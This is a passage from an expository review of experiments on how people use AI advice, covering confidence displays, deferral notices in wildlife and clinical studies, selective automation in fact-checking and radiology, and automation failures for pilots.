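*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), by Wang and four co-authors, recommends, based on this experiment, that medical software show records on similar cases. Four of the five ran the experiment. The article describes such records as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident, but the experiment's results support a weaker claim. People who saw these records followed confident errors somewhat less than people who saw confidence figures, but the difference was not statistically significant, and both groups followed them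 more than people who saw only the prediction. The participants were also not physicians.

### Doubt expressed in words

Most people who use a language model don't see its confidence as a percentage and have to judge its reliability from its wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well 301 people could do this. Participants read each question with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's accuracy and with its internal probability, which participants did not see.

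Readers overestimated how often the models were right. They also had more confidence in longer explanations, even when the answers were no more accurate. In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations in three lengths, with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence. Readers gave higher estimates when the wording was more confident. When the wording matched the model's internal probability, readers were better at estimating the model's accuracy and at telling right answers from wrong ones.

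The models are now old, and the researchers chose questions that the models answered correctly only 50% to 63% of the time. Readers might overestimate a newer model by less because it would get more of the questions right. Matching words to probabilities would also do little for a model like GPT-5.6-sol, because nearly every answer would sound certain.

In their 2024 paper *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers included first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often and gave more accurate answers themselves. They seemed to improve because they followed fewer of the engine's wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

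In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants became more confident after reading the AI's explanation, but their accuracy was 48.8%, compared with 49.8% when they saw only its prediction.

### The pooled evidence

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, compared the performance of human-AI teams with that of the person alone and the AI alone. On average, teams did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Teams tended to gain when the person was better alone and to lose when the AI was.

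The meta-analysis also found no significant difference in how well teams did with and without a display of the AI's confidence. This is weak evidence that the display has no effect, because the experiments it compared also differed in their tasks, participants and models. Real effects in opposite directions, like those Tejeda Lemus and colleagues found with their worst and best classifiers, could also average out to near zero.

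## Experiments in which the system withholds advice or hands over the case

People behave differently when a model withholds its prediction than when there is no model. In one experiment, a notice that a model had deferred made volunteers more accurate. In another, a similar notice led clinicians to leave more patients untreated. In both, people scored higher when the system hid unreliable predictions than when it showed them.

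### Wildlife images that a model had deferred

Bondi and colleagues used pictures from Snapshot Serengeti, a conservation project whose cameras are triggered by movement. Wind or heat can also trigger them, so about seven in ten pictures are empty. A model sorts the pictures into "animal" and "no animal" and defers the most ambiguous 1% to a person. The researchers estimate that a person would need at most three hours to check a month's deferred pictures, compared with 302 hours for all of them.

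In the experiment, 198 people each judged 80 deferred pictures, chosen so that the model's prediction was right on half of them. Each person saw 20 pictures with a notice that the model had deferred, 20 with its prediction, 20 with both and 20 with neither. The table shows how often people were right. The last column is approximate because it is calculated from averages in the paper.

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
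|---|---|---|
| No deferral notice | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Deferral notice | 61.9% | about 59% |

The notice helped and the prediction hurt, and both effects were statistically significant. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people took the notice to mean that a picture was difficult, so they concentrated harder. The study did not record how long people spent on each picture, so this explanation is untested.

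Another possibility is that the notice made people suspect a hidden animal, so they said "animal" more often. That could have made them more accurate without any extra effort, because the project's volunteers tend to make their mistakes on pictures that do contain an animal. The paper doesn't report missed animals and false sightings separately, so we can't tell whether this happened.

The 58.4% also doesn't quite measure how well people do without AI. Participants knew that a model was sorting the pictures, but nobody told them that it had deferred all 80. They may have assumed that a picture with no notice was easy and looked at it less carefully.

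Showing the predictions lowered accuracy because wrong ones swayed people more than right ones. Without a deferral notice, a correct prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. People already tended to agree with the model when it was right, so a correct prediction could change fewer answers. By these figures, showing predictions would neither raise nor lower accuracy if the model were right on about 63% of deferred pictures. Before the researchers balanced the sample, the model was right on 58% of the pictures it deferred, so in ordinary use showing its predictions would lower accuracy by less than one point.

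### Clinicians and the message "the model defers to you"

Jabbour and colleagues studied a harder decision, in which one patient can need several treatments. They gave 259 clinicians from nine US states case files based on real patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how they would treat each patient. The condition has three common causes, each with its own treatment: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). A patient can have any combination of the three, or none.

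Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The AI gave each of those six patients three scores from 0 to 100, one for each cause. For three of the six patients, at least one score was misleading. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the scores. The other 134 saw "the model defers to you" in place of each misleading score and still saw the patient's other scores.

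The table covers only the conditions for which the system would withhold its prediction.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Needless treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions removed the extra needless treatments but none of the extra missed ones. Jabbour and colleagues point out that a missed treatment may do more harm than a needless one in this condition.

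One explanation is that clinicians read a deferral as "no disease". Suppose the screen shows a high score for heart failure, a low one for COPD and a deferral message for pneumonia. A clinician may assume that the model would have flagged pneumonia if there had been any sign of it. The researchers had tried to prevent this by requiring clinicians in this group to confirm, before going on, that a deferring model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition".

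If clinicians read silence as "no", they should have missed more diseases and made fewer false diagnoses. Both changes appeared in the diagnoses, which clinicians recorded separately from treatments, but neither was statistically significant. Missed diseases rose from 39% without AI to 46% under withholding, and false diagnoses fell from 28% to 21%. The treatment figures fit this explanation less well, because needless treatments did not fall below the level without AI.

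Another explanation Jabbour and colleagues suggest is availability bias, the tendency to judge something likely because it comes to mind easily. A high score for heart failure brings that diagnosis to the clinician's mind, and the diagnosis may then seem to explain the whole illness. Under either explanation, when a prediction is hidden, clinicians judge without the model's number, but their judgement still depends on what else the screen shows.

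The drop in correct treatment decisions from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was. The paper compares each AI group with the cases treated without AI, and does not test the difference between 50% and 55%. The cases without AI always came first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison. Withholding looks better on diagnostic accuracy, which the researchers had chosen in advance as their main outcome. Clinicians were right 63% of the time without AI, 53% with the misleading predictions and 62% when the system withheld them.

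The withholding rule was also unrealistically good, because the researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to build it. It hid every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the predictions it hid were correct. A real system has to rely on something like the model's confidence, so it would show some wrong predictions made with high confidence and hide more correct ones.

Even so, the experiment gives a rough idea of the best that withholding could achieve. The system always showed 107 of its 135 predictions, and these were 91% accurate. On those conditions, clinicians made the correct treatment decision 76% of the time without AI, 81% when they saw every prediction and 83% under withholding. Weighting both kinds of condition by how common they were gives about 73% for clinicians alone, 75% for full display and 77% for withholding. Always following the model would have been correct 74% of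 the time. The differences are small and the confidence intervals wide, but withholding had the highest overall accuracy despite the missed treatments.

### Prior experience with decision tools

The rise in missed treatments came mainly from clinicians who said they had never used a decision support tool in practice. Their rate of missed treatments rose from 30% without AI to 43% when the system withheld advice. Among clinicians who had used such a tool, the rate rose from 35% to 37%, and accuracy returned fully to its earlier level of 61%.

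People may learn from experience what it means when a tool withholds advice, but this evidence for it is weak. The withholding group included only 37 experienced users, and Jabbour and colleagues did not test the difference because the study was too small. Experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians rather than nurse practitioners or physician assistants. Profession alone does not seem to explain the result, since missed treatments rose by about ten points among both physicians and non-physicians.

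### Why the two experiments differ

The two studies compared deferral notices with different baselines. Bondi and colleagues compared pictures with and without a notice, in a task where people knew a model was involved. Jabbour and colleagues compared deferred conditions with cases that clinicians had treated before they heard of the model. A notice could therefore be better than withholding advice without explanation and still be worse than having no AI.

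The experiments also differed in what the screen showed when the system deferred. For a picture, it showed either no other advice or a prediction about that same picture. Deferred diagnoses appeared beside scores for other diseases, which people could use to interpret the missing advice.

The effort explanation may also apply only to the photograph task. Clinicians rated the relevant cases as slightly harder under withholding than without AI (1.27 against 1.17 on a four-point scale), so they too seem to have taken the message as a sign of difficulty, but they did not become more accurate. Looking again at a photograph can reveal a distant gazelle, but rereading a patient's file may not settle whether the patient has pneumonia.

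Finally, the same change in behavior could produce both results. A notice that shifts people towards one answer improves accuracy if they were giving that answer too rarely, and otherwise reduces it. Without separate error rates for the wildlife pictures, we can't check whether this happened. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results would hold for other data or other levels of expertise, although the notice also helped two wildlife experts who took the same survey.

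### Suppressing advice that tends to mislead

A rule for withholding a model's advice can be based on how people respond to the advice as well as on how often the model is right. Medical researchers call one version AI suppression. In an experiment on knee injuries, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals examined 200 MRI scans for a torn ligament, once alone and once with an AI's diagnosis and confidence. Their average accuracy rose from 87% to 96% with the AI. Across 8,000 readings, they corrected 833 wrong diagnoses and changed 132 right ones to wrong ones.

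The AI misled clinicians most often when its output was in the middle of the range. The screen showed low confidence for these cases, and the researchers had warned clinicians not to rely on low-confidence diagnoses. Showing low confidence was therefore not enough to protect the clinicians, who said in interviews afterwards that the AI had not misled them at all.

The researchers then calculated what would happen if the system hid its diagnosis on the 16 scans in the riskiest range. Misled diagnoses would fall from 132 to 77, but 27 corrections would be lost. Total mistakes would fall from 290 to 265, a reduction of 25 in 640 readings, or about 4%. This was a simulation, however, based on the answers clinicians gave when they worked alone. If a deferral message lowered accuracy on those scans by four percentage points, the reduction would disappear. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues,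 accuracy dropped by seven points, though the drop was not statistically significant.

*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a later simulation, found that suppressing predictions helps the team more when the person is more accurate than the model, and that showing every prediction is better when the model is more accurate. In many cases, suppression also made the results fairer than those of people working alone.

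### Handing over the cases that suit people

People do better and enjoy the work more when a system gives them the cases they are good at, whether or not they know why they got them. Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues tested this in *Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) with 196 people who sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories. Their system handed over a picture when it estimated that the person was more likely to be right than it was.

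Two groups each received 20 of the handed-over pictures, but only one group knew that an AI had chosen them. A third group worked on 20 pictures drawn at random from the full test set.

| | Accuracy | Satisfaction (1–5) | Belief in own ability (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handed-over pictures, told | 84.5% | 3.65 | 5.29 |
| Handed-over pictures, not told | 83.7% | 3.62 | 5.37 |
| Random pictures | 67.1% | 3.35 | 4.63 |

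The model would have been right on only 60% of the pictures the system handed over. The team reached 80.0% accuracy, compared with 75.8% for the model alone and 67.1% for people alone, so it achieved complementarity. Judging by these figures, the system handed over only about one picture in six.

The system had picked pictures that people find easy, while the third group got an ordinary mix, so the 17-point gap between the first and last rows doesn't mean that delegation made people better at the task. Hemmer and colleagues attribute part of the gain to people's greater belief in their own ability, but they measured that belief after the task, when sorting easier pictures may already have raised it.

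The first two rows are the fairer test of whether knowing about a handover changes behavior, and they show no detectable difference. But with about 65 people in each group, the experiment could have missed an effect of three or four points, about the size Bondi and colleagues found.

People seem to be worse than models at deciding what to hand over. *Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI* describes an image-sorting experiment in which results were best when the AI delegated to people the images it was uncertain about. People could in theory have done even better by choosing which images to give the AI, but even when they tried to delegate well, they failed because they misjudged which images were hard.

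### Effects that build up over many cases

People also form expectations about which cases a system hands over. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) first showed that deferral systems tend to hand over cases from classes that were rare in their training data. When three such systems each deferred 10% of a set of chest X-rays, they deferred 38% to 48% of those showing a collapsed lung.

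Pesenti and colleagues then had 226 people sort 150 deferred pictures of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". Some people got an even mix and others got mostly one kind. Those with a lopsided set were less accurate on the more common kind, whichever it was. The researchers compare them to students in a multiple-choice test who have answered B five times in a row and start to doubt that the sixth answer is also B. This explanation is tentative because it comes from exploratory analyses.

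Here people made more mistakes on the common cases, whereas the usual worry about screening is that they overlook rare ones. They apparently made these mistakes because they expected a more even mix. If so, a hospital could help its radiologists by telling them how many of the deferred scans are likely to show disease.

Withholding some advice can also change how people treat the advice they do get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight personal finance decisions. One group got AI advice every time, while the other saw the message "No advice available" on two randomly chosen decisions. Both groups then got sound advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option.

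| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skill highly | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else | 73% | 68% |

The difference between the two groups of people was statistically significant, but the small drop in the second row was not. People responded according to how skilled they thought they were, and their actual accuracy did not predict their response.

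Abstention seems to have kept the self-rated experts from tiring of advice. Among those whose first answer was wrong, acceptance of the AI's advice fell from 57% to 41% over the session when it always advised, but went from 61% to 67% when it sometimes abstained. These experts also reported less mental effort with the abstaining AI, although in the researchers' statistical model the lower effort accounts for only about two percentage points of acceptance.

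For a designer worried about under-response, this is a benefit of withholding that simulations don't capture. It is less clearly a benefit for oversight, because the AI's advice was always good and the experiment can't show whether the experts would also have accepted more bad advice.

### Wording and training

The deferral messages differed between these experiments, but no experiment compared one wording with another. A clinician who reads "The model defers to you" can't tell whether the model found nothing or could not decide. A message such as "pneumonia not assessed" might work better, because it would correct the misreading while the clinician is deciding. Jabbour and colleagues gave their knowledge check only once, before the first case with AI.

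Making clinicians consider each disease separately is unlikely to be enough. The survey already required them to rate the likelihood of all three diseases for every patient, so they can't have just forgotten the disease that had no score.

Instructions alone may also change little. Wolczynski and colleagues tested their instructions on 360 people until readers found them clear, and told participants that the AI would give advice when this was likely to help. Yet self-rated experts in the two groups accepted advice at similar rates until the AI first withheld it, after which the rates differed.

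That and the pattern among clinicians who had used decision tools before both suggest that practice cases could help. Jabbour and colleagues suggest formal training so that clinicians keep considering the deferred conditions. The training could include cases in which the model defers but the patient has the disease, with the true diagnosis given immediately afterwards. Clinicians would then learn from their own mistakes that a deferral doesn't rule a disease out.

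## Experiments that compare or combine the two designs

Agarwal and colleagues tested full display and selective automation with the same participants, and the share of correct decisions was about 2.5 percentage points higher with selective automation. To find the best version of each design, they first measured how accurate people are at every level of confidence a model can show. These measurements show which cases software should decide and whether people should see the model's confidence on the rest.

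### Measuring what people do with the number

The method covers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true. Suppose a calibrated model gives a statement a probability x of being true. V(x) is the chance that a person who sees x classifies the statement correctly. If software decides instead, it answers "true" when x is above one half and "false" otherwise, so its chance of being right is x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Software should therefore decide when

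V(x) < max(x, 1 − x),

and a person should decide the other cases.

At x = 0.9, for example, the software is right 90% of the time. If people who see "90%" are right only 85% of the time, automating these cases raises accuracy by five percentage points. At x = 0.5, the software is no more accurate than chance, so anyone who knows something about the subject will do better.

A person who combined the evidence perfectly would never do worse than the model, because they could always copy its answer. Automation can therefore raise accuracy only where people misuse the model's displayed confidence, as the radiologists did in the 1,000-scan example when the model was confident.

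The shape of V also determines whether to show people the exact number on the cases they keep. If the designer hides it, people know only the average for the group. Suppose half the statements have a probability of 40% and half 60%, so the average is 50%. If people are right 66% of the time when they see 40% or 60% but only 62% of the time when they see 50%, showing the exact numbers raises accuracy by four percentage points. In general, showing exact numbers is best when V is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the curve never passes below it. V could bend the other way if confident numbers made people stop checking, and a vaguer display might then work better.

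All this assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability a message conveys. For example, people who see a message of 70% must be equally accurate whether every statement in the group has a probability of 70% or half have 50% and half have 90%. If the assumption holds, researchers can measure V once, under full display, and use it to predict the results of untried designs.

### The fact-checking experiment

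The researchers used 41,969 statements that annotators had written from Wikipedia pages and labelled as true or false. About 65% were true. The AI was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, without web access. For each statement, the researchers computed a score by comparing the probabilities GPT-4o gave to answering "true" and "false". They calibrated this score by sorting the statements into 200 groups and using the share of true statements in each group. The AI alone was correct on about 73.3% of the statements, only eight percentage points better than calling every statement true.

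In the first stage, 1,501 American adults each judged 30 statements. For each statement, they saw the AI's probability and a link to a Google search, and gave their own probability on a slider. They could look up anything they liked. The researchers told them the right answer after each statement. Participants were paid 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy.

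Participants were right 73.5% of the time, about as often as the AI. They did better than the AI when its probability was 50%, getting 62% of those statements right, but they would have done better by copying it when its probability was below 33% or above 69%. Because V was also approximately convex, the best design was to automate the statements in those two ranges and show people the AI's exact probability on the rest.

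In the second stage, 2,000 new participants judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five designs, in random order. The researchers had publicly registered the designs in advance. Under the two designs with automation, participants saw only the statements left to people, and the researchers calculated the software's accuracy on the others from its calibrated probabilities. The last column of the table averages people's time over all statements, counting zero time for automated ones.

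| Design | Software decides when the probability is | People see | Right overall | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | Share of all statements that are true (65%) | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| Full display | – | Exact probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| Three-level display | – | 24%, 57% or 81% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| Automation, no display on the rest | Below 39% or above 68% | Average for the remaining statements (57%) | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
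| Automation, display on the rest | Below 33% or above 69% | Exact probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Only the designs with automation achieved complementarity. With full display, people were more accurate than they were without AI, but still a point less accurate than the AI alone.

After software had handled the cases where the AI was confident, showing people the AI's confidence score on the rest produced a gain of only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. V is nearly flat in the middle of the confidence range, so people did about as well with one mid-range score as with another. For the same reason, a display with three confidence levels worked as well as exact scores.

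Asking people for their own view and merging it with the AI's would not have helped much either. The researchers built a statistical model that combined participants' answers under full display with the AI's probabilities, and it was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 74.9% for the best design they tested.

### Errors that nobody sees

Automation improved accuracy, but it also meant that people did not see many of the errors. The published averages imply that software decided about two thirds of the statements and got a fifth of those wrong when there was no display on the rest. That is roughly 130 unseen errors in every 1,000 statements, about half of all the errors under that design.

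With the three-level display, which covers the same ranges, people decided those statements with the AI's assessment in view and made about 150 errors. Having a person look at every confident case therefore added about 20 errors per 1,000 statements and more than doubled the human time. A fact-checking service might still accept the extra errors and time if it expected its reviewers to notice when the AI began to fail in a new way, which the experiment did not test.

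### How well the predictions held up

The first-stage data predicted the accuracy of all five designs to within 1.6 percentage points. The largest error was for people without AI, who were right 68.9% of the time instead of the predicted 67.3%, probably because statements on which the AI is confident are also slightly easier for people. This mildly violates the assumption behind V.

Unlike simulations on recorded decisions, V also accounts for people changing their judgments when they know which cases software has handled. Suppose software labels every statement above 58% as true and leaves the rest to people without showing them the AI's numbers. Records of unaided decisions suggest that people would get 61.2% of the remaining statements right. The estimate from V is 65.3%, because people who know that software has removed the likely true statements will expect more of the others to be false.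 The researchers didn't test this design, so the higher figure is a prediction.

### Why people gave the AI too little weight

People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a probability of 100% than when it gave 50%. Part of this gap may arise because statements the AI is confident about are easier, so a fairer comparison is with similar statements shown without the AI's probability. Seeing the probability cut the time by seven seconds when it was above 75%, but by only one second when it was between 25% and 75%.

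This loss of effort barely reduced people's own accuracy. The researchers estimated how often people would have been right using only their own evidence, and seeing the AI's number lowered that rate by 0.1 points overall. The only clear drop was 2.7 points, on statements that the AI rated as probably false.

Participants' overconfidence in their own information did much more harm than giving the AI the wrong weight. Of the statements they called certainly false, 29% were true, and of those they called certainly true, 16% were false. The researchers estimated that removing this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, correcting the weight given to the AI would raise it by only 0.1, and using both sources perfectly would raise it by 2.2. They had not registered this analysis in advance, and it relies on a simplified model in which everyone combines the evidence the same way.

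If people already give the AI's advice roughly the weight it deserves, urging them to trust it more doesn't address the cause of under-response. Training them to doubt their own first judgement might work better, but the experiment didn't test any training.

Exaggerating the AI's confidence would help here only until people learned to correct for it. The researchers calculated an accuracy of 74.7% for people who took the exaggerated numbers at face value, nearly as high as under the best design with automation. For people who had learned to correct the numbers, they calculated 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% that participants reached in the first stage with unexaggerated numbers. The exaggerated display shows every probability of 75% or more as 100%, so even people who know about the exaggeration can't tell a strong prediction from a moderate one.

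### How far the fact-checking result reaches

The participants were laypeople who checked neutral statements from an encyclopedia. When the researchers reviewed 50 statements, they disagreed with the labels on three and could not decide on three others.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and it had to answer from memory while participants could search the web. A current model with web access would probably be confident and correct about far more of these statements. The researchers' rule would then automate more of them, unless people also got better at using the model's number. V could also change, since people might respond differently to an AI they knew was better.

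Accuracy was the only goal, and every error counted the same. The method can use other goals if researchers can measure them. When the researchers looked for the display that would make people agree with the AI most often, they got a two-level signal that amounts to "true" or "false". Some goals, such as keeping reviewers able to catch future failures, would be much harder to measure in a 40-statement session.

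### Radiologists with the same choice

Professionals also gain less from a model's predictions than they could, but for a different reason. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2023), 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients. They saw the X-ray alone, with an AI's probabilities for various diseases, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The researchers judged the answers against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of these diseases have no definitive test.

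The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. The predictions improved diagnoses when the AI was highly confident but made them worse when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure and made the diagnoses of confident ones worse. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve diagnoses, so the radiologists had useful information to add but combined it badly with the AI's predictions.

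The two groups' habits can be compared with a simple formula:

log-odds of the final judgement = b × (log-odds from the AI) + c × (log-odds from the person's own evidence).

If the two sources are independent and neither answer is more likely at the outset, b and c should both be 1. The fact-checking study by Agarwal and colleagues gives estimates for both groups. The last column applies these estimates to the earlier example, in which the model's probability is 80% and the physician's own evidence implies 25%.

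| | Weight on the AI (b) | Weight on own evidence (c) | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 1 | 57% |
| Fact-checkers | 0.8 | 1.6 | 34% |
| Radiologists | 0.26 | 0.87 | 36% |

Both groups end up on the wrong side of 50%, the fact-checkers mainly because they overrate their own evidence and the radiologists mainly because they discount the AI's. The fact-checking paper suggests that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. This explanation is a guess, since the two studies also differed in task and model.

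In the radiology study, Agarwal and colleagues found that the AI's predictions made some diagnoses worse because radiologists treated each prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Under-response alone can't explain this harm.

The degree of overlap between the human's evidence and the AI's may also explain why the two experiments disagree about showing uncertain predictions. The fact-checkers' evidence came from web searches and GPT-4o's came from its training, so the two were close to independent. Seeing an uncertain prediction did not measurably harm the fact-checkers' performance, but it did harm that of radiologists, whose evidence overlaps with the AI's.

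The radiology team then calculated the best division of work, weighing diagnostic quality against the cost of radiologists' time. Most patients would go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more patients would benefit from a radiologist working with AI. Unlike the fact-checking researchers, the team did not test its division of work on new participants. The AI also came from a 2019 paper, so the best division could be different with a current one.

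### Showing advice only where it helps

Where a person has to make every decision, the designer can still measure which advice is worth showing. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, base the choice on the value of information. For a case x, this is

VoI(x) = r₀(x) − r₁(x),

where r₀ is people's error rate on such cases without the advice and r₁ is their error rate with it. The best rule shows the advice where this value is positive. If there is a limit on how often the system can show it, for instance because the advice requires a costly test, the rule picks the cases with the largest values.

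An invented example with three kinds of email shows how this differs from a confidence threshold.

| Email | AI's confidence | People right without advice | People right with advice | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude scam | 98% | 97% | 97% | 0 |
| Well-forged invoice | 90% | 60% | 80% | +20 points |
| Odd but genuine newsletter | 55% | 80% | 70% | −10 points |

A rule that withholds the AI's answer when its confidence is below 85% would show the answer for both the scam and the invoice. The value-of-information rule would show it only for the invoice, because nobody needs help with the scam. The two rules would differ more on a case where the AI is confident but people tend to overrule it when it is right and follow it when it is wrong.

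The rule requires decisions made with and without advice on the same kinds of cases. A person can judge an email for the first time only once, so the researchers compare two similar groups, one that sees the advice and one that doesn't. They train one model to estimate a case's correct category and others to estimate how often people in each group would misclassify the case, given that category. The estimated value of showing the advice is the difference between the groups' estimated error rates.

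They first tried the method on recorded decisions. On a set of real emails, some fraudulent, people were right about 79% of the time without advice and 76% with it. Accuracy rose to about 81% when the method could show advice on up to 30% of emails. With a higher limit, the method began to show advice where it wrongly predicted a benefit, and accuracy dropped slightly below 79%. For distorted photographs, the advice was a prediction set and usually helped. Accuracy was about 77% without it, 85% with it and 86% under the best selective rule.

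Giacchetta and colleagues also tested a rule that uses only uncertainty. It shows advice on the cases where a model is most uncertain, on the theory that people need help there. On the emails, this rule never did better than showing no advice at all, which shows that advice doesn't necessarily help on hard cases. But because the rule does the opposite of withholding, the result is not evidence against hiding low-confidence predictions.

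These records include people's responses to advice, unlike simulations that use only unaided decisions. But the people in them saw advice on every case or on none, and they might respond differently to advice that appears only occasionally.

### Advice that people asked for

The team then ran two user studies, one with emails and one with photographs, with 545 participants in total. Each person judged 20 items. For half the participants, the learned rule decided when to show the AI's advice. The others could ask for it up to 6 or 14 times, depending on the group. The table combines the results for the two limits. "Followed" means choosing the AI's label for an email or any label in the set for a photograph. It counts only items on which the learned rule would show advice.

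| | Rule decides | Person asks |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs: right answers | 80% | 77% |
| Photographs: advice followed | 91% | 93% |
| Emails: right answers | 82% | 83% |
| Emails: advice followed | 85% | 96% |

The learned rule did significantly better on photographs and about the same on emails. People followed unrequested advice significantly less often on emails, which the researchers suggest may be why the rule had no advantage there. They calculated that if the AI's answer had been final whenever the system showed it, in effect a form of selective automation, accuracy on emails would have risen from 82% to 85%.

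The researchers acknowledge that the studies do not establish whether people resist advice they did not ask for. People who ask for help are probably already unsure, and unsure people are more likely to accept an answer whether or not they asked for it. A cleaner test would give people the same advice on items they wanted help with, sometimes on request and sometimes unprompted.

Resistance may also help people catch more of the AI's mistakes, though it may slightly lower their accuracy when the AI is reliable. On emails, people who got unrequested advice seemed less accurate when it was right but more accurate when it was wrong. The second finding is tentative because the AI was wrong in only 75 of the 1,227 email judgements in this comparison.

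The studies had no group that always saw advice and none that saw it on randomly chosen items, so they can't show whether the learned rule works better in live use than always showing advice. On items without advice, participants were told that the AI had determined that assistance was not required, and some may have taken this as a sign that the item was easy. This message also differed from the deferral notices that affected people's accuracy in earlier experiments.

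### Deferral combined with prediction sets

Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, developed an earlier mixed design that leaves some cases entirely to people and shows them a prediction set for the others. They did this because prediction sets can become too long to be useful. When sorting small photographs into 100 categories, one standard method listed more than 15 possible answers for a fifth of the images.

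Their system first learns to defer the images on which people are likely to do better than the model. It then sets the cut-off for the lists using only the images it keeps. Those images are easier for the model, so shorter lists contain the right answer just as often. With the method they used in their experiments, deferring 20% of images shrank the average list from 3.8 answers to 2.4.

In a test with 60 people and 15 images, those who used the combined system were right 76% of the time, compared with 67% for those who saw an ordinary set on every image. They also rated the system as more useful and trusted it more.

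The choice of images favored the combined system because the ordinary sets for all three deferred images lacked the right answer. People who saw those sets chose one of the listed wrong answers 93% of the time. A real deferral rule would also hide some sets that contain the right answer. On the other 12 images, both kinds of set contained the right answer, and accuracy was 88% with the shorter sets and 81% with the ordinary ones, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

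The results on the three deferred images are the most informative for oversight. When the list of possible answers omitted the right one, almost nobody chose an answer outside it, even though offering a list looks cautious. People did somewhat better when left to judge alone, and the published averages imply that they were then right on a little over a quarter of those images.

### Learning when to advise

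A system can also stay silent because it expects the person to reject its advice. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, start from the observation that contradictory advice costs an expert time and effort, and that experts who get too much of it may stop listening. Their system estimates the probability that a person will accept a contradiction, partly from how confident the person is. By its training objective, contradicting the person is worthwhile when

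(chance of acceptance) × (person's chance of error − advice's chance of error) > α,

where α is the cost of dealing with a contradiction, measured in errors.

Suppose a physician has a 60% chance of being wrong about a patient, and the system's advice has a 30% chance of being wrong. If the physician would accept the advice half the time, giving it would prevent an expected 0.15 errors. With a threshold α of 0.10, the system should give the advice. If the physician is very sure and would accept the advice only a fifth of the time, the expected reduction falls to 0.06 errors, and the system should withhold it.

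In tests on five datasets, the method generally balanced accuracy and effort better than similar rule-based systems. But the tests used simulated people, so the results don't show how real experts would react to the silence.

The rule also makes a system likely to stay silent when people are confident and wrong, as participants in the fact-checking experiment often were. The most confident people are the least likely to accept a contradiction, and the system would learn this from their behavior. Its silence would save them the effort of rejecting its advice, but it would also remove a warning that might have made them check.

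## Studies of pilots, drivers and physicians when automation fails

A session of 40 short statements can't show whether people would notice a system starting to fail after months of working well. Researchers in aviation, driving and industrial control have studied that problem for decades. Few of their experiments involve a model's confidence, but many compare two kinds of system, those that inform people and those that act for them, and measure how well people step in when the system fails.

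### Describing the situation or commanding an action

Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tail can require nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who follows a wrong diagnosis may make things worse. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine pilots had no decision aid, nine had a status display that described the icing, and nine had a command display that told them how to respond. Both displays were sometimes wrong.

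When the information was accurate, both displays helped pilots handle the ice. When it was inaccurate, pilots with a display did worse than those with no aid, especially with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk fields, including medicine, unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

Groups of nine are small, but the result makes sense. A pilot can check a report of ice on the tail against how the aircraft is handling, but has less to check when told to raise the nose.

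The finding applies most directly to the advice people see under full display or withholding. A designer can show either a description of the patient's condition ("pneumonia, 96%") or a command ("start antibiotics") without changing the model or the threshold. The distinction almost disappears in a task like fact-checking, where the prediction "false" is also the decision.

### More automation and harder falls

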